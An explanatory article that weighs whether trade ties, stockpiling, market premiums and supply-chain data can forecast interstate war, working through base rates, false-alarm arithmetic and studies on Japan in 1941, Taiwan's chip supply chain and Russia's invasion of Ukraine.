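# Can Trade and Supply Chain Data Forecast War Between States?

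## What a war forecast is and how to judge one

A war forecast is an estimate of the probability that particular states will go to war within a stated period. In *Introduction*, the opening article of a journal issue on forecasting in peace research, Hegre, Nygård and colleagues (2017) reserve "forecast" for outcomes that have not yet happened, while "prediction" can also cover past cases. Much statistical work on war predicts only past cases, whose outcomes the researchers already knew.

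Economic data interest forecasters because an attacking army needs fuel, food, ammunition, money and ships, and its government has to buy, store or move most of these before the attack. These purchases and movements leave traces in customs returns, shipping signals, central-bank accounts and market prices. Other countries and private firms publish much of this data, whether or not the attacker wants them to.

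### What counts as a war

Most statistical studies rely on the Correlates of War project, an academic effort to list every war since 1816. Sarkees's *The COW Typology of War* defines an interstate war as sustained combat between the regular armed forces of two or more recognised states, with at least 1,000 battle-related deaths among their troops within twelve months. A state counts as a participant if it loses 100 troops or sends at least 1,000 into active combat. The project's *COW War Data, 1816* (2010) describes its file of warring pairs, which dates a war's onset (its start, as distinct from its continuation) from the first battle, regardless of any declaration.

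Few events meet these conditions. *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2019) finds 95 interstate wars in the project's data, the earliest in 1823 and the latest in 2003. A new one began every 1.91 years on average, with gaps of up to 18 years. Most were much smaller than the wars people remember. *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* (2025) gives a median of 7,900 battle deaths, compared with 16.6 million in the Second World War. The total of 95 is approximate. *A deeper look at interstate war data* presents a rival list that applies the same rules, and reports many coding errors in the original.

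Clauset also tested the timing of wars. He could not distinguish the gaps between them from those produced by a process in which a new war is equally likely every year, whatever happened the year before. The time since the last war anywhere in the world is therefore almost no help in forecasting the next one.

Uppsala University's conflict data program (*UCDP*, 2026) reports eight conflicts between states in 2025, up from two in 2023 and the most since its series began in 1946. *Conflict trends* (Rustad, 2026) gives four for 2024. These counts use a threshold below 1,000 deaths, so the list from the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) includes the clashes between Thailand and Cambodia as well as Russia's war against Ukraine. Two years of higher counts are weak evidence that the underlying rate of war has changed. When Clauset simulated histories with a constant rate of war, most of them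 contained a stretch at least as peaceful as the decades after 1945 by chance, and violent stretches like that of the two world wars were not rare either.

A militarized dispute is a case in which one state threatens, displays or uses force against another. Most disputes never become wars. Correlates of War's *Militarized Interstate Disputes (v5.0)* records about 300 disputes for 1993 to 2001 alone, which produced over 500 disputing pairs because one dispute can involve several states. Disputes are frequent enough to build a statistical model on and wars barely are, so many models of "conflict" are models of disputes. Success at predicting border shootings does not show that such a model can predict an invasion.

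The usual unit in these models is the dyad-year, one pair of countries observed for one year. India and Pakistan in 1998 are one dyad-year, and the same pair in 1999 is another. Miller's *You don't need to analyze international conflict by just confrontation onsets* describes dyad-year models of onset and escalation as the most common way to study the causes of conflict between states. King and Zeng (2001), in *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data*, assembled 303,814 dyad-years since the Second World War and found conflict in 1,042, or 0.34 percent. Most of the dyad-years without conflict provide very little information, because they pair countries such as Burkina Faso and St. Lucia that have hardly any relationship.

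Any such percentage depends on the number of possible pairs of states. Harrison and Wolf (2011), in *The Frequency of Wars*, count about 1,000 possible pairs in 1870 and over 17,000 by the end of the twentieth century, after the empires had broken up. In their data, the number of disputing pairs rises by about 2 percent a year from 1870 to 2001, while the number of disputes per possible pair shows no trend. Disputes can therefore become much more common without the average pair becoming more likely to have one.

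### Which countries, and when

Predicting that a war will start within weeks or months is much harder than identifying which pairs of countries face a higher risk of war over the coming years.

Slow-moving facts, such as a shared border, a recent war or a claim to the same territory, help a lot in identifying which pairs of states are at risk of war. Beck, King and Zeng (2000), in *Improving Quantitative Studies of International Conflict*, argued that risk is concentrated in a small number of pairs and that causes of war have large effects only there. For example, if Iran and Iraq became slightly more democratic, their risk of war might fall sharply, while a slight loss of democracy in Swaziland and St. Lucia would have no measurable effect. This would explain why findings in the field, including those on trade, change so much from article to article, because an average over all pairs mixes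 a few large effects with hundreds of thousands of negligible ones.

A model that ranks pairs of states well by their risk of war may still not predict when a war will start. Beck and his co-authors knew of no earlier yearly model that had given any international conflict a probability above 50 percent. Their own did so for about 17 percent of disputes, but Gleditsch, in *Ornithology and varieties of conflict*, points out that these were typically new incidents in old territorial quarrels. Repeat events between hostile neighbours are far easier to forecast than surprises. Gleditsch and Ward (2013), in *Forecasting is Difficult, Especially about the Future*, attribute part of the difficulty to the fact that many models use features that never change and leave out what the two states are quarrelling over. A fixed feature, such as a long-settled border, cannot explain why a war starts at a particular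 time.

Mueller and Rauh (2021), in *The Hard Problem of Prediction for Conflict Prevention*, measured how much the risk of conflict depends on recent violence. They used monthly data for single countries and counted any month with a death from organised violence as conflict. Just after fighting stops, the chance that it starts again is close to 40 percent. After ten quiet years it is about 0.2 percent. They call forecasting for these quiet countries the "hard problem". The same difficulty applies to forecasting wars between states that have long been at peace, in addition to the argument that some wars may be unpredictable in principle.

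### Four ways economic data could carry a warning

Trade dependence may change a country's incentive to fight. A country that sells much of its output to a neighbour, or buys its fuel there, loses income if it attacks. Harrison and Wolf quote Norman Angell, who argued in 1910, four years before the First World War, that robbery no longer paid for people whose wealth rested on credit. On this basis, a forecaster can use yearly trade figures to estimate the risk of war between each pair of countries. These estimates help predict which countries might fight, but are much less useful for predicting when. Whether trade lowers the risk at all is disputed.

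A government planning an attack may also prepare its economy for war and sanctions by stockpiling grain, oil and metals and moving its money out of reach of foreign courts. The forecaster compares this year's purchases with what prices and past buying would predict, and treats any excess as the signal. But governments also stockpile because prices are low, a harvest was bad or they fear being attacked.

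Traders and insurers may anticipate a war. They lose money if they ignore a real danger, so part of the price of oil, government bonds and ship insurance reflects the possibility of fighting. That part is called the war-risk premium. A sudden rise in it can be a warning, but it reflects what traders believe, and their beliefs may rest on public news.

Finally, military logistics can show up in commercial traffic. Armies move tanks on railway wagons and charter civilian ferries and cargo ships, taking them off their normal routes. Ships report their identity and position by radio through the Automatic Identification System (AIS), so outsiders can follow some of these movements as they happen. Large military exercises change traffic in much the same way.

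### Measures of a good warning

Forecasters share a small vocabulary for judging whether a warning was any good.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | How often the event happens in general, before anyone looks at a signal | A pair that starts one war in 100 years has a base rate of 1 percent a year |
| False alarm | A warning that no war follows | Freight rates jump, analysts warn of an attack, and peace holds |
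| Precision | The share of warnings that the event follows | Two wars after ten warnings: 20 percent |
| Lead time | How long before the onset somebody could have read the warning | A state hoards grain in March, the figures appear in June, war starts in July: one month |
| Out-of-sample test | A check on cases that played no part in building the model | Build the model on 1950–1990 and score it on 1991–2000 |
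| Brier score | The average squared gap between forecast probabilities and what happened (0 is perfect) | A forecast of 0.2 scores 0.64 if war comes and 0.04 if it does not |
| AUC | The chance that a model ranks a random case that led to conflict above a random case that did not (0.5 is guessing) | At 0.75, the model gets three such comparisons in four right |

The grain example shows that a signal can exist without being useful. The hoarding began four months before the war, but outsiders could not have known about it for the first three months.

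*Learning from the Past and Stepping into the Future* (Ward, Metternich and colleagues, 2013) applied these measures to one of the best-known statistical models of civil war, by the political scientists James Fearon and David Laitin. Fearon and Laitin built their model to explain civil wars and didn't claim it could forecast them, but it was a fair test of how well an explanatory model can forecast. Ward's team fitted it to data up to 1999 and calculated each country's risk for the next ten years, in which 33 civil wars began. They then had to choose a cutoff above which a probability counted as a warning. At 0.5, the model caught two of the 33 wars and raised no false alarms. At 0.1 it caught 15, with 256 false alarms, and at 0.05 it caught 21, with 508. Lowering the cutoff caught more wars but raised more false alarms, which VoxEU's *Why we fail to prevent civil wars* describes as a trade-off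 between false negatives (conflicts the model missed) and false positives (warnings not followed by conflict).

At the 0.1 cutoff the precision was about 5 percent, so roughly 19 warnings in 20 were wrong. Yet the model's Brier score was 0.029, which looks close to perfect because civil wars are rare and the model mostly predicted peace. Ward and colleagues' figures imply around 1,300 country-years, and a forecast of zero risk for every one of them would have scored about 0.025, slightly better than the model. A Brier score for a rare event therefore means little unless it is compared with the score of that all-zero forecast. The AUC of 0.65 is a better guide here, and it shows that the model did better than guessing, though not by much.

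Many of the model's variables were still statistically significant. Mueller and Rauh had a similar result with economic data. Commodity prices are central to recent research on the causes of conflict, but Mueller and Rauh could not forecast outbreaks well using the prices of 60 commodities, weighted by each country's exports. A factor can make violence more likely and still be a poor guide to where it will happen next.

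### The base rate at work

Suppose two rival states have a 1 percent chance of going to war in any given year, and a signal, such as an unexplained surge in grain and fuel imports, appears in 80 percent of the years that lead to war and in 5 percent of other years. These numbers are invented, and they make the signal more reliable than real ones tend to be.

Now take 1,000 such years. Ten of them lead to war, and the signal appears in eight of those. The other 990 do not, and the signal appears in 5 percent of them, which is 49.5. So the signal appears 57.5 times, and war follows eight times. In the notation of probability this is Bayes' rule:

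P(war | signal) = (0.80 × 0.01) / (0.80 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.99) = 0.008 / 0.0575 ≈ 14 percent

A signal that catches four wars in five, and stays silent in 95 percent of peaceful years, is still wrong about six times out of seven. The peaceful years are so numerous that a small share of them outweighs most of the wars. The result changes a great deal with the base rate, even though the signal itself stays the same:

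| Base rate per year | Chance of war given the signal | False alarms per correct warning |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 percent | 1.6 percent | 62 |
| 0.34 percent (King and Zeng's average) | 5.2 percent | 18 |
| 1 percent | 14 percent | 6 |
| 5 percent | 46 percent | 1.2 |
| 10 percent | 64 percent | 0.6 |

A surge in imports deserves much more attention when the importing country has troops on a contested border than when it has no enemies. Economic signals are therefore most useful when political knowledge has already narrowed down which countries might go to war.

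The table also shows why short-range warning is difficult. A 1 percent yearly risk, spread evenly, is about 0.08 percent a month. A monthly signal with the same 80 percent detection rate and 5 percent false alarm rate raises the chance of war in the next month to only 1.3 percent.

Reducing false alarms helps far more than detecting the few wars the signal misses. If the signal appeared before every war, the chance of war when it appears would rise from 14 percent in the original example to 17 percent. If it appeared in 1 percent of peaceful years instead of 5, that chance would rise to 45 percent. Most writing about economic warnings starts from a famous war and works backwards to the signs that preceded it. That method can estimate how often the signal appears before wars (the 80 percent), but not how often it appears in peaceful years (the 5 percent), because it leaves out the years when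 the same signs appeared and no war followed. Researchers can fill this gap without studying every peaceful case. King and Zeng show that they can take every war and a small random sample of peaceful cases, apply a correction, and lose little accuracy.

A second signal of the same quality would raise the 14 percent to about 72 percent if the two were independent, but such signals rarely are. Oil prices, tanker insurance and share prices can all jump on the same headline, in which case they are closer to one signal than to three.

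A signal that raises the chance of war from 1 percent to 14 percent makes war 14 times as likely. King and Zeng call the 14 percent an absolute risk and the ratio a relative risk, and they advise researchers to report both probabilities behind the ratio where they can. Whether the increase justifies acting depends on the cost of acting and the loss it would prevent. Suppose a food importer could spend $1 million on an alternative supplier and so avoid a $20 million loss if war broke out. At a 1 percent risk, the expected loss is $200,000, so the supplier isn't worth the money. At 14 percent, it is $2.8 million, so the company should pay, even though about six times in seven it won't need the supplier.

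Mueller and Rauh build the same reasoning into a model of a government that tries to prevent conflict. The cutoff for intervening should be lower when a missed conflict would do more damage, and higher when interventions are less effective. In the published version, they estimate that acting on their imperfect forecasts would save over $1 trillion compared with waiting for conflict to break out, even if the interventions worked rather badly, and $13 trillion if they worked well. Those sums come from a deliberately simple model and concern mainly violence inside countries. For war between states, the harm done by a false alarm varies enormously with the response. Little is lost by ordering a closer look at satellite pictures on a 14 percent forecast, but mobilising an army is expensive, and the other side may take it for the start of an attack.

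## Trade ties between countries as a predictor of war

The base rate of war varies widely between pairs of countries. Thoenig (2024), in *Trade in the shadow of war*, calculated it from Correlates of War data for 1816 to 2014. The average pair had a dispute that reached the level of war in 0.02 percent of years. For pairs less than 1,000 km apart, the figure was 0.16 percent, or about once in 600 years. Trade might explain some of the variation that distance doesn't. If it does, a forecaster could adjust a pair's estimated risk of war based on how much the two countries trade.

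Trade data can help forecast war only if trade changes the risk of war and the data improve a forecast that already accounts for distance, past fighting and military power. Most of the research examines whether trade changes the risk, and much less of it tests whether trade data improve a forecast.

### Three theories of trade and war

People have argued for centuries that trade prevents war. Montesquieu wrote in 1748 that two nations that trade become dependent on each other. In the modern version of the argument, war interrupts trade, so a government with a lot of trade to lose has a reason to settle its quarrels. The political scientists John Oneal and Bruce Russett tested this statistically in the 1990s and found fewer disputes between countries that traded more.

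Thoenig cites estimates by the economists Reuven Glick and Alan Taylor that war cuts trade between the countries fighting it by 85 percent and their trade with neutral countries by 12 percent. They also estimate that the Second World War cost the average participant a permanent 6.6 percent of GDP a year, and that lost trade added about 2.5 percent.

The opposing argument is that dependence makes a country vulnerable. A country that buys its oil from a rival can lose its supply in a crisis, and it may try to seize the oil first. Trade can also shift the balance of power. Garfinkel and Syropoulos (2025), in *Interstate Conflict and International Trade*, describe a model in which trade makes two rivals richer but benefits the smaller one more in proportion to its size. The smaller country then spends a larger share of its gains on weapons, and the larger country's military lead shrinks, sometimes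 by enough to outweigh its gains from trade.

In work that began in 1996, the political scientist Katherine Barbieri found that countries that traded more had more conflict. Hers is the best-known evidence that trade can make war more likely. Martin, Mayer and Thoenig (2008), in *Make Trade Not War?*, point out that she didn't control for distance. Neighbours trade a lot and also fight a lot, so leaving out distance can make trade look dangerous when the real cause is proximity. This weakens her evidence, but the argument about vulnerability doesn't depend on it.

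With his theory of trade expectations, also from 1996, Dale Copeland tries to account for both sides. As Pham and Scholten (2026) summarise it in *The Chain of Peace*, the theory is that trade keeps the peace only while leaders expect to keep their access to foreign markets and resources. If a dependent country's leaders expect to lose that access, they have a reason to fight while they still have supplies.

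Suppose a country buys 80 percent of its oil from a rival. This dependence makes an attack less likely if trade works mainly by raising the cost of war, but more likely if it works mainly by creating fear. On Copeland's theory, the 80 percent figure is of little use unless the forecaster knows whether the country's leaders expect the oil to keep coming. Customs agencies publish import figures, but forecasters have to infer leaders' expectations from embargoes, tariffs and speeches.

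### Trade with a rival and trade with everyone else

Martin, Mayer and Thoenig point out that if trade promotes peace, the huge growth of world trade since 1945 should have made disputes rarer, but there is no clear sign that it did in the 1990s, when trade grew especially fast. To explain this, they separate a country's trade with its potential enemy from its trade with everyone else.

Their model begins with a dispute between two countries, for example over a border. The two governments negotiate, and if the talks fail there is a war. Peace is worth more to the two countries together than war, so a deal that suits both is always possible in principle. But each government knows things about its own prospects in a war, such as the state of its army, that the other side can only guess. Each is tempted to exaggerate how well it would do, because that wins bigger concessions. Each is also tempted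 to be modest, so that the talks don't collapse. When war would cost the two sides little compared with peace, exaggeration wins out and some negotiations fail. The chance of failure is:

P(war | dispute) = 1 − (P − W₁ − W₂)² / (4V² × W₁ × W₂)

P is what peace is worth to the two countries together, W₁ and W₂ are what each expects to get from a war, and V measures how much each side doesn't know about the other. The term in brackets is the two countries' combined loss from choosing war over peace, and the chance of war falls as this loss grows.

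Trade affects the risk of war between two countries by changing how much they would lose from fighting. The more they trade with each other, the more they would lose, because a war would interrupt that trade. They would lose less if they also traded with countries that could replace the lost partner, as when a country can buy its steel from twenty others.

Martin and colleagues tested whether trade between two countries predicts conflict, using 223,788 observations from 1950 to 2000, each covering one pair of countries in one year. They counted every dispute in which a state displayed or used force. They measured trade as imports relative to GDP, using figures from four years earlier because trade can fall before a dispute begins. Their logit model, which estimates the probability of a yes-or-no event, controlled for distance, shared borders, alliances, democracy, voting at the United Nations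 and the pair's disputes in the previous 20 years. They also let the effect of trade vary with distance, since neighbours have more to quarrel about.

Both effects had the predicted sign. To show their size, Martin and colleagues recalculated the risk of a dispute in 2000 between countries less than 1,000 km apart as if trade had not grown since 1970.

| Trade levels in the calculation | Yearly chance of a dispute |
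|---|---|
| Actual levels in 2000 | 4.46 percent |
| Trade between the two countries returned to its 1970 level | 4.81 percent |
| Trade with everyone else returned to its 1970 level | 3.41 percent |
| Both returned to their 1970 levels | 3.67 percent |

Growing trade between these neighbouring countries made disputes slightly less likely, but their growing trade with the rest of the world made disputes more likely by a larger amount. Together, the two changes raised the probability of a dispute by about a fifth, from 3.67 to 4.46 percent. Martin and colleagues compare this increase to wiping out 20 years of peace between two neighbours. The effect was much smaller for countries 1,000 to 2,000 km apart, and close to zero beyond that.

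The finding about trade with everyone else held up in nearly all of their checks. The finding about trade between the two countries was less robust. It was significant only at the 10 percent level in the main model, and it disappeared when they compared each pair only with itself in other years. They attribute this to poor trade records for countries in conflict. To address the problem, they used instrumental variables, meaning outside influences that change trade but have no other link to whether the two countries fight. One was based on the European Union's tariff cuts for poor countries, and the other on how far a pair lies from large economies. With these variables, both effects were as predicted.

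Ito (2025), in *Trade and War, Revisited*, a study for Japan's Research Institute of Economy, Trade and Industry (RIETI), could not reproduce the results of the analysis with data for 1976 to 2014. Using trade from four years earlier, he found no significant effect of either kind. The expected pattern appeared only when he used trade and disputes from the same year, but in that case the disputes may have reduced the trade. After he corrected values in the published tariff variable that made no sense to him, the instruments no longer worked. He studied different years and counted only disputes in which a state used force, so his results do not straightforwardly refute the original analysis. They still weaken the case for forecasting with trade data, because forecasters can only use trade figures from before a dispute.

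Ito then built his own model, which compares each pair of countries with itself over time and controls for whatever was happening in each country that year. In this model, more trade is associated with fewer disputes, but the effect is small. His estimate implies that doubling the trade between two democracies lowers their yearly chance of a dispute by about 0.03 percentage points, compared with an average chance of about 0.44 percent across the data.

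Other studies in Thoenig's survey are also divided. Morelli and Sonno (2017) found fewer disputes between countries that traded more with each other relative to their trade with everyone else. Vicard (2012) found that between 1950 and 1991, trade with the rest of the world made disputes more likely to become wars, while trade between the two countries had no clear effect. He also found that membership of the same customs union or common market cut the chance of a dispute becoming a war by about two-thirds, even after allowing for trade. This suggests that part of the peace between close trading partners comes from their regular meetings and shared institutions.

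### Import dependence and the threat of blockade

In *Growth, Import Dependence and War*, Bonfatti and O'Rourke (2014) try to explain why Japan, the rising power, attacked the United States, the leading power, in 1941. Theories of war between a leading power and a rising one usually predict that the leading power will attack first, before its rival catches up, because the rival can't commit to behaving well once it is stronger.

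The model has a leader, a follower that is catching up, and a third country that sells raw materials. Every year the leader and the follower must divide something they both want, such as influence over a region. They can agree on a split or fight, and the winner of a war takes everything from then on. Neither can make a binding promise about future years, so a country that expects to be much weaker next year may prefer to fight now, even if the other side offers it everything this year.

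The follower's army needs industry and raw materials, and the follower has to import many of the raw materials. If the leader can blockade it, the follower must fight with whatever it produces at home. Suppose, as an invented example, that the follower's industry grows by half relative to the leader's while its home supply of raw materials halves. The loss of raw materials outweighs the industrial growth, so the follower would do worse in a war next year than in one this year, even though its economy is catching up. A blockade would also cut off more trade each year, so the follower has two reasons to attack early. In this model, if a blockade were impossible, only the leader would ever have a reason to start a war.

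Japan fits this description well. Its industrial output grew 6.7 percent a year between 1920 and 1938, compared with 1.2 percent in the United States. By the eve of the war it produced only about a fifth of the crude oil it used and a sixth of the iron ore, and in 1936 two-thirds of its oil came from the United States. Military planners concluded that Japan needed its own sources of supply. It invaded Manchuria in 1931 and the rest of China in 1937, but the war in China increased its need for imports from the West. The United States responded by restricting exports of scrap iron, aviation fuel and other goods, and in July 1941 it cut off oil. Japan had some reserves, but they were running down, and its planners took the shortage as an argument for immediate war.

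The model is less useful for predicting the next such war. Bonfatti and O'Rourke say that wars between leading powers are too rare for a statistical test, and list several countries that caught up without attacking anyone. Nobody could have blockaded the United States when it overtook Britain, so the model doesn't predict a war there. China is harder for the model to explain. When they wrote, China's dependence on imports and its share of the world economy had been rising for three decades, and it had not attacked its trading partners. A forecaster who treated rapid growth and rising import dependence as a warning would have raised a false alarm about China year after year.

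### Goods that an invader cannot capture

Japan went to war partly for oil fields in Southeast Asia, and oil fields keep their value after a conquest. Pham and Scholten argue that modern supply chains are different, and that the kind of goods two countries trade matters more than the amount. They say trade deters war when it includes a good that has no substitute, comes from only one or two suppliers, and would be useless to a conqueror.

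Pham and Scholten's main example is Taiwan. The Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes the world's most advanced computer chips, and many people think this protects the island because a war would cut off the supply. Pham and Scholten argue that if TSMC could make chips entirely by itself, China would have more reason to invade, since it could capture the factories and run them. Capture would be pointless because TSMC depends on other countries. A Dutch company, ASML, is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. Speciality chemicals come from Japan, and design software comes from the United States, South Korea and Europe. If any of these suppliers stopped delivering, the factories would stop too.

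Ito replaced total trade with a measure of how much two countries use each other's parts and materials in the goods they export, and found that stronger links of this kind also went with fewer disputes. The effect nearly vanished, however, between two authoritarian states.

The Taiwan argument is hard to test because there has been no war so far, and almost every pair of countries is at peace in almost every year. Copeland's theory also supports the opposite conclusion. Western restrictions on sales of chips or chip-making machines to China give its leaders a reason to expect worse access in future, which is the condition under which, in his theory, dependence becomes dangerous. Pham and Scholten would answer that China couldn't solve its problem by seizing TSMC, whereas Japan could hope to solve its own by seizing oil. That is persuasive as long as China's leaders agree.

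### Russia's invasion of Ukraine

The most common objection to the idea that trade prevents war is that Russia sold large amounts of energy to Europe and still invaded Ukraine in 2022. The case is also useful because Thoenig had the data to work out what a trade-based model would have shown before the invasion.

He extends the model of Martin and colleagues so that it can produce a figure for any pair of countries. The chance that they settle a dispute without war is:

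Chance of settlement = (C₁ + C₂ + v)² / 16.3²

C₁ and C₂ are each country's cost of war, as a percentage of its consumption. The term v is any non-economic preference for peace or war, which Thoenig sets to zero because he cannot measure it. The 16.3 represents how uncertain the two sides are about each other. If C₁ and C₂ add up to more than 16.3, a settlement is certain in the model.

For two countries of similar military strength, the combined cost is roughly:

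C₁ + C₂ = 16 + 0.461 × B − 0.054 × M

The 16 is the sum of an 8 percent productivity loss on each side, an average from past wars. B is the two countries' imports from each other, and M is their imports from everywhere else. Both are percentages of each country's spending, added together for the two countries. Imports from elsewhere reduce the cost of war because they partly replace what the damaged home economy can no longer produce cheaply.

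In 2018, B was 7.3 for Russia and Ukraine and M was 65.5. The combined cost is therefore 16 + 3.4 − 3.5, or about 15.8, and the chance of settlement is (15.8 / 16.3)², or 94 percent. Thoenig gives figures for other pairs in the same year:

| Pair | Chance of settling a dispute, from 2018 trade |
|---|---|
| China and the United States | 100 percent |
| Russia and Ukraine | 94 percent |
| India and Pakistan | 73 percent |
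| Greece and Turkey | 54 percent |
| Average pair under 1,000 km apart | 53 percent |
| Israel and Egypt | 44 percent |

Ranking the danger of war by this table would have put Russia and Ukraine well below Greece and Turkey. Thoenig offers the figures as an illustration of his method and warns against treating them as definitive. They also apply only once a dispute has begun, and Russia and Ukraine had a very serious one. Still, the trade data contributed little to the result, because the two trade terms almost cancel out and nearly everything else comes from the 8 percent loss, which is the same for every pair. The unmeasured value that leaders place on fighting matters much more. If the two leaderships together had valued fighting at 4.3 percent of consumption, the chance of settlement would have dropped from 94 to 50 percent.

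The trend in the model's estimates was more informative than their level. Ukraine had been shifting its trade away from Russia since the 1990s, and the cost to Ukraine of a war with Russia fell from 18 percent of consumption in the mid-1990s to under 9 percent in 2018. The estimated chance of settlement stayed at 100 percent until 2014 and then began to fall. That decline was consistent with a growing risk of war, but it did not indicate that an invasion would happen in 2022.

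Defenders of the link between trade and peace have several answers to the objection about Europe. In the model of Martin and colleagues, Russia's trade with Germany counts as trade with countries other than Ukraine, which makes a war with Ukraine more likely unless Russia expects Germany to stop buying. Pham and Scholten say that Russia could redirect its energy exports after 2022 with manageable disruption, so the trade was replaceable. Ito argues that leaders who can ignore voters and businesses can ignore the cost of lost trade. In his data, trade between a democracy and a partly democratic or authoritarian state had about a quarter of the effect of trade between two democracies, or slightly less. His source classes Russia as partly democratic from around 2012.

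These answers are all reasonable, and a single war can't refute a claim about probabilities. But if trade with third countries can encourage or deter a war, depending on whether those countries would impose sanctions, a forecaster in 2021 needed to predict the sanctions before interpreting the trade figures.

### Testing trade on disputes the model has not seen

The studies so far estimate the effect of trade from past disputes. Whether trade helps a forecast is a question for out-of-sample tests.

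Beck, King and Zeng picked out about 17 percent of disputes with a neural network, a formula with many adjustable numbers that a computer tunes to fit the data. Such a model can give trade a large effect for two hostile neighbours and none for two distant islands, without anyone specifying this in advance. Scott de Marchi and two co-authors replied in 2004 that the neural network added little, because a fuller version of an ordinary logit model forecast disputes about as well.

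A later study publishes enough detail to work out how many of its warnings were wrong. Marwala (2007), in *Modeling and Controlling Interstate Conflict*, trained a neural network on disputes between 1946 and 1992. He gave it seven facts about each pair of countries: trade dependence, democracy, alliance, relative power, distance, whether they shared a border, and whether one was a major power. He used only pairs that were neighbours or included a major power, and left out the large number of pairs that had no realistic chance of fighting. The network learned from 500 disputes and 500 peaceful dyad-years, and he tested it on the rest. The better of his two versions gave these results:

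| | Network warned of a dispute | Network predicted peace | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A dispute began | 286 | 106 | 392 |
| Peace held | 6,851 | 19,494 | 26,345 |

The network predicted 73 percent of the disputes and correctly classified 74 percent of the peaceful years, with an AUC of 0.82. But only 286 of its 7,137 warnings were correct, a precision of 4 percent, which means about 24 false alarms for every correct warning.

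The result doesn't depend on the details of this network. Any method that correctly classified 75 percent of disputes and 75 percent of peaceful years would catch 294 of the 392 disputes here and raise 6,586 false alarms, for a precision of 4.3 percent. Precision is this low because peaceful years outnumbered disputes by 67 to one.

The network gives so many false alarms partly because it was trained on equal numbers of disputes and peaceful years, so its warning threshold was set as if the two were equally likely. A higher threshold would produce fewer false alarms but miss more disputes. The test also understated the network's precision, because more than half of all the disputes went into the training set, which left them unusually rare in the test set. If the network had the same success rates on all 27,737 dyad-years, its precision would be about 8.5 percent, or 11 false alarms for each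 correct warning.

The test was too easy in another respect. The training and test cases come from the same years, so the network could train on one year of a dispute and be tested on another year of the same dispute. A real forecast has to predict the future from past data. Wars would be even harder to predict because they are much rarer than disputes.

Marwala also asked which of the seven facts most influenced the network's predictions, and trade dependence came first, ahead of relative power and democracy. He then found that changing trade dependence alone turned every dispute the network had predicted into a prediction of peace. This shows how the network responds to its inputs, not that more trade would have prevented those disputes. Ito's estimate, in which doubling trade changes the risk by a few hundredths of a percentage point, suggests that it mostly wouldn't have. The high ranking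 also doesn't prove that trade improved the forecasts. Countries that trade a lot also tend to be close, rich and friendly, so another variable might have predicted the outcomes equally well. Testing this would require building the model with and without trade and comparing the two versions on new cases.

### A real cause can be a poor predictor

A statistically significant effect is unlikely to be zero, but with enough data, researchers can be confident about an effect too small to help with forecasting.

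Two hypothetical groups of neighbouring country pairs are alike except for their trade. Using figures from Martin and colleagues, one group has the trade patterns of 1970 and a 3.67 percent yearly chance of a dispute, and the other has the patterns of 2000 and a 4.46 percent chance. In 1,000 dyad-years, the first group would have about 37 disputes and the second about 45. With around 5,000 independent dyad-years in each group, the difference in rates would be significant at the usual 5 percent level, and researchers could reasonably report that trade patterns affect the risk of conflict.

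Now suppose a forecaster uses the same information to warn about every pair in the high-risk group. More than 95 percent of the warnings are wrong, and the forecaster misses the 37 disputes in the other group, which are 45 percent of the total. The signal's AUC is about 0.53, barely better than guessing. Trade does change the risk in this example, but outcomes in the two groups overlap so much that knowing a pair's group barely helps predict whether it will have a dispute.

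By the same calculation, the growth of trade is even less useful for predicting wars. Thoenig's base rate of war between countries under 1,000 km apart is 0.16 percent a year. If the growth of trade raised that risk by a fifth, as it did for disputes, it would add one war in nearly 3,000 dyad-years.

Beck, King and Zeng argued that an effect can be small on average but large in a few places, and trade may matter a great deal for a handful of hostile pairs of countries. Martin and colleagues' results by distance fit that idea. But forecasters can already identify hostile neighbours from history and geography, so trade data is useful only if it improves on forecasts made with that information.

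### Trade ties change too slowly to date a war

Trade ties change over time, unlike the fixed features that Gleditsch and Ward blamed for some failed forecasts, but for most pairs of countries they change slowly. Among the neighbouring pairs that Martin and colleagues studied, typical openness to the rest of the world grew by 60 percent in 30 years, or about 1.6 percent a year. At that pace, openness is almost the same in the year a war begins as in the year before.

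To predict when a war will start, a forecaster needs to compare the same pair of countries at different dates. When Martin and colleagues did this without instrumental variables, the peaceful effect of trade between the two countries disappeared. Most of the evidence for that effect came from comparing pairs that trade a lot with pairs that trade little, which gives no information about timing.

Governments can also change trade suddenly, through embargoes or blockades that can be dated. The American oil embargo on Japan began in July 1941, over four months before Japan attacked Pearl Harbor that December. On Copeland's theory, such events are worth watching because they change what leaders expect. So far, though, sanctions have not worked well as a general warning sign. In one version of Martin and colleagues' model, pairs of countries with sanctions between them were somewhat more likely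 to have a dispute four years later, but the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. A test over a few months might give a different result.

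## Trade flows in the months before a war

Firms may react to the danger of war before governments do. An importer that expects war with its supplier's country has reason to find another supplier, and a bank has reason to refuse credit for the shipment. If enough firms act this way, trade between the two countries will fall before the fighting starts. A forecaster could use that fall to estimate when a war might begin, whereas yearly trade levels change too slowly for this purpose.

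Firms have reasons to keep trading even when they expect a war. Exporters earn money from each extra month of sales, and an importer that fears losing its supplier may buy more while it still can. Firms also may not expect the war, because a government planning a surprise attack tries to hide its plans.

### Whether trade falls before the fighting

Long (2008), in *Bilateral Trade in the Shadow of Armed Conflict*, examined whether firms trade less when they expect conflict, using trade between pairs of countries from 1984 to 1997. He could not observe firms' expectations, so he inferred them from signs such as hostility between the two governments and political risk inside each country. Trade was lower where these signs pointed to future conflict, even after accounting for the drop associated with actual fighting. This is a correlation, and hostile countries may trade little for reasons unrelated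 to firms' fears.

In *Rivalries, War, and Trade*, Garfinkel, Linask and Zylkin (2025) used data on trade between 195 countries from 1950 to 2019 and compared each pair's trade with what the same two countries traded with everyone else. Trade between countries that would be in conflict two years later was already about 16 percent below normal. In a separate estimate, trade was 27 percent below normal between countries that would be in conflict at some point in the next ten years.

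These are averages over many conflicts, some of them small. Garfinkel and her co-authors count any year with at least 25 battle deaths as a conflict year, far below the threshold for an interstate war. The two-year estimate also includes pairs that were already fighting and were still fighting two years later, so it doesn't isolate the period before a first battle.

Such a fall is harder to use as a warning because hostility can reduce trade for decades without leading to war. The same study examines strategic rivalries, in which two governments regard each other as military threats, whether or not they ever fight. Rivalry reduced trade by about 17 percent on average, and 61 percent of the pairs that had a rivalry never had a conflict. Accounting for rivalry also cut the estimated effect of fighting on trade from 48 to 31 percent, so earlier studies had attributed to war some of the damage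 caused by the hostility around it.

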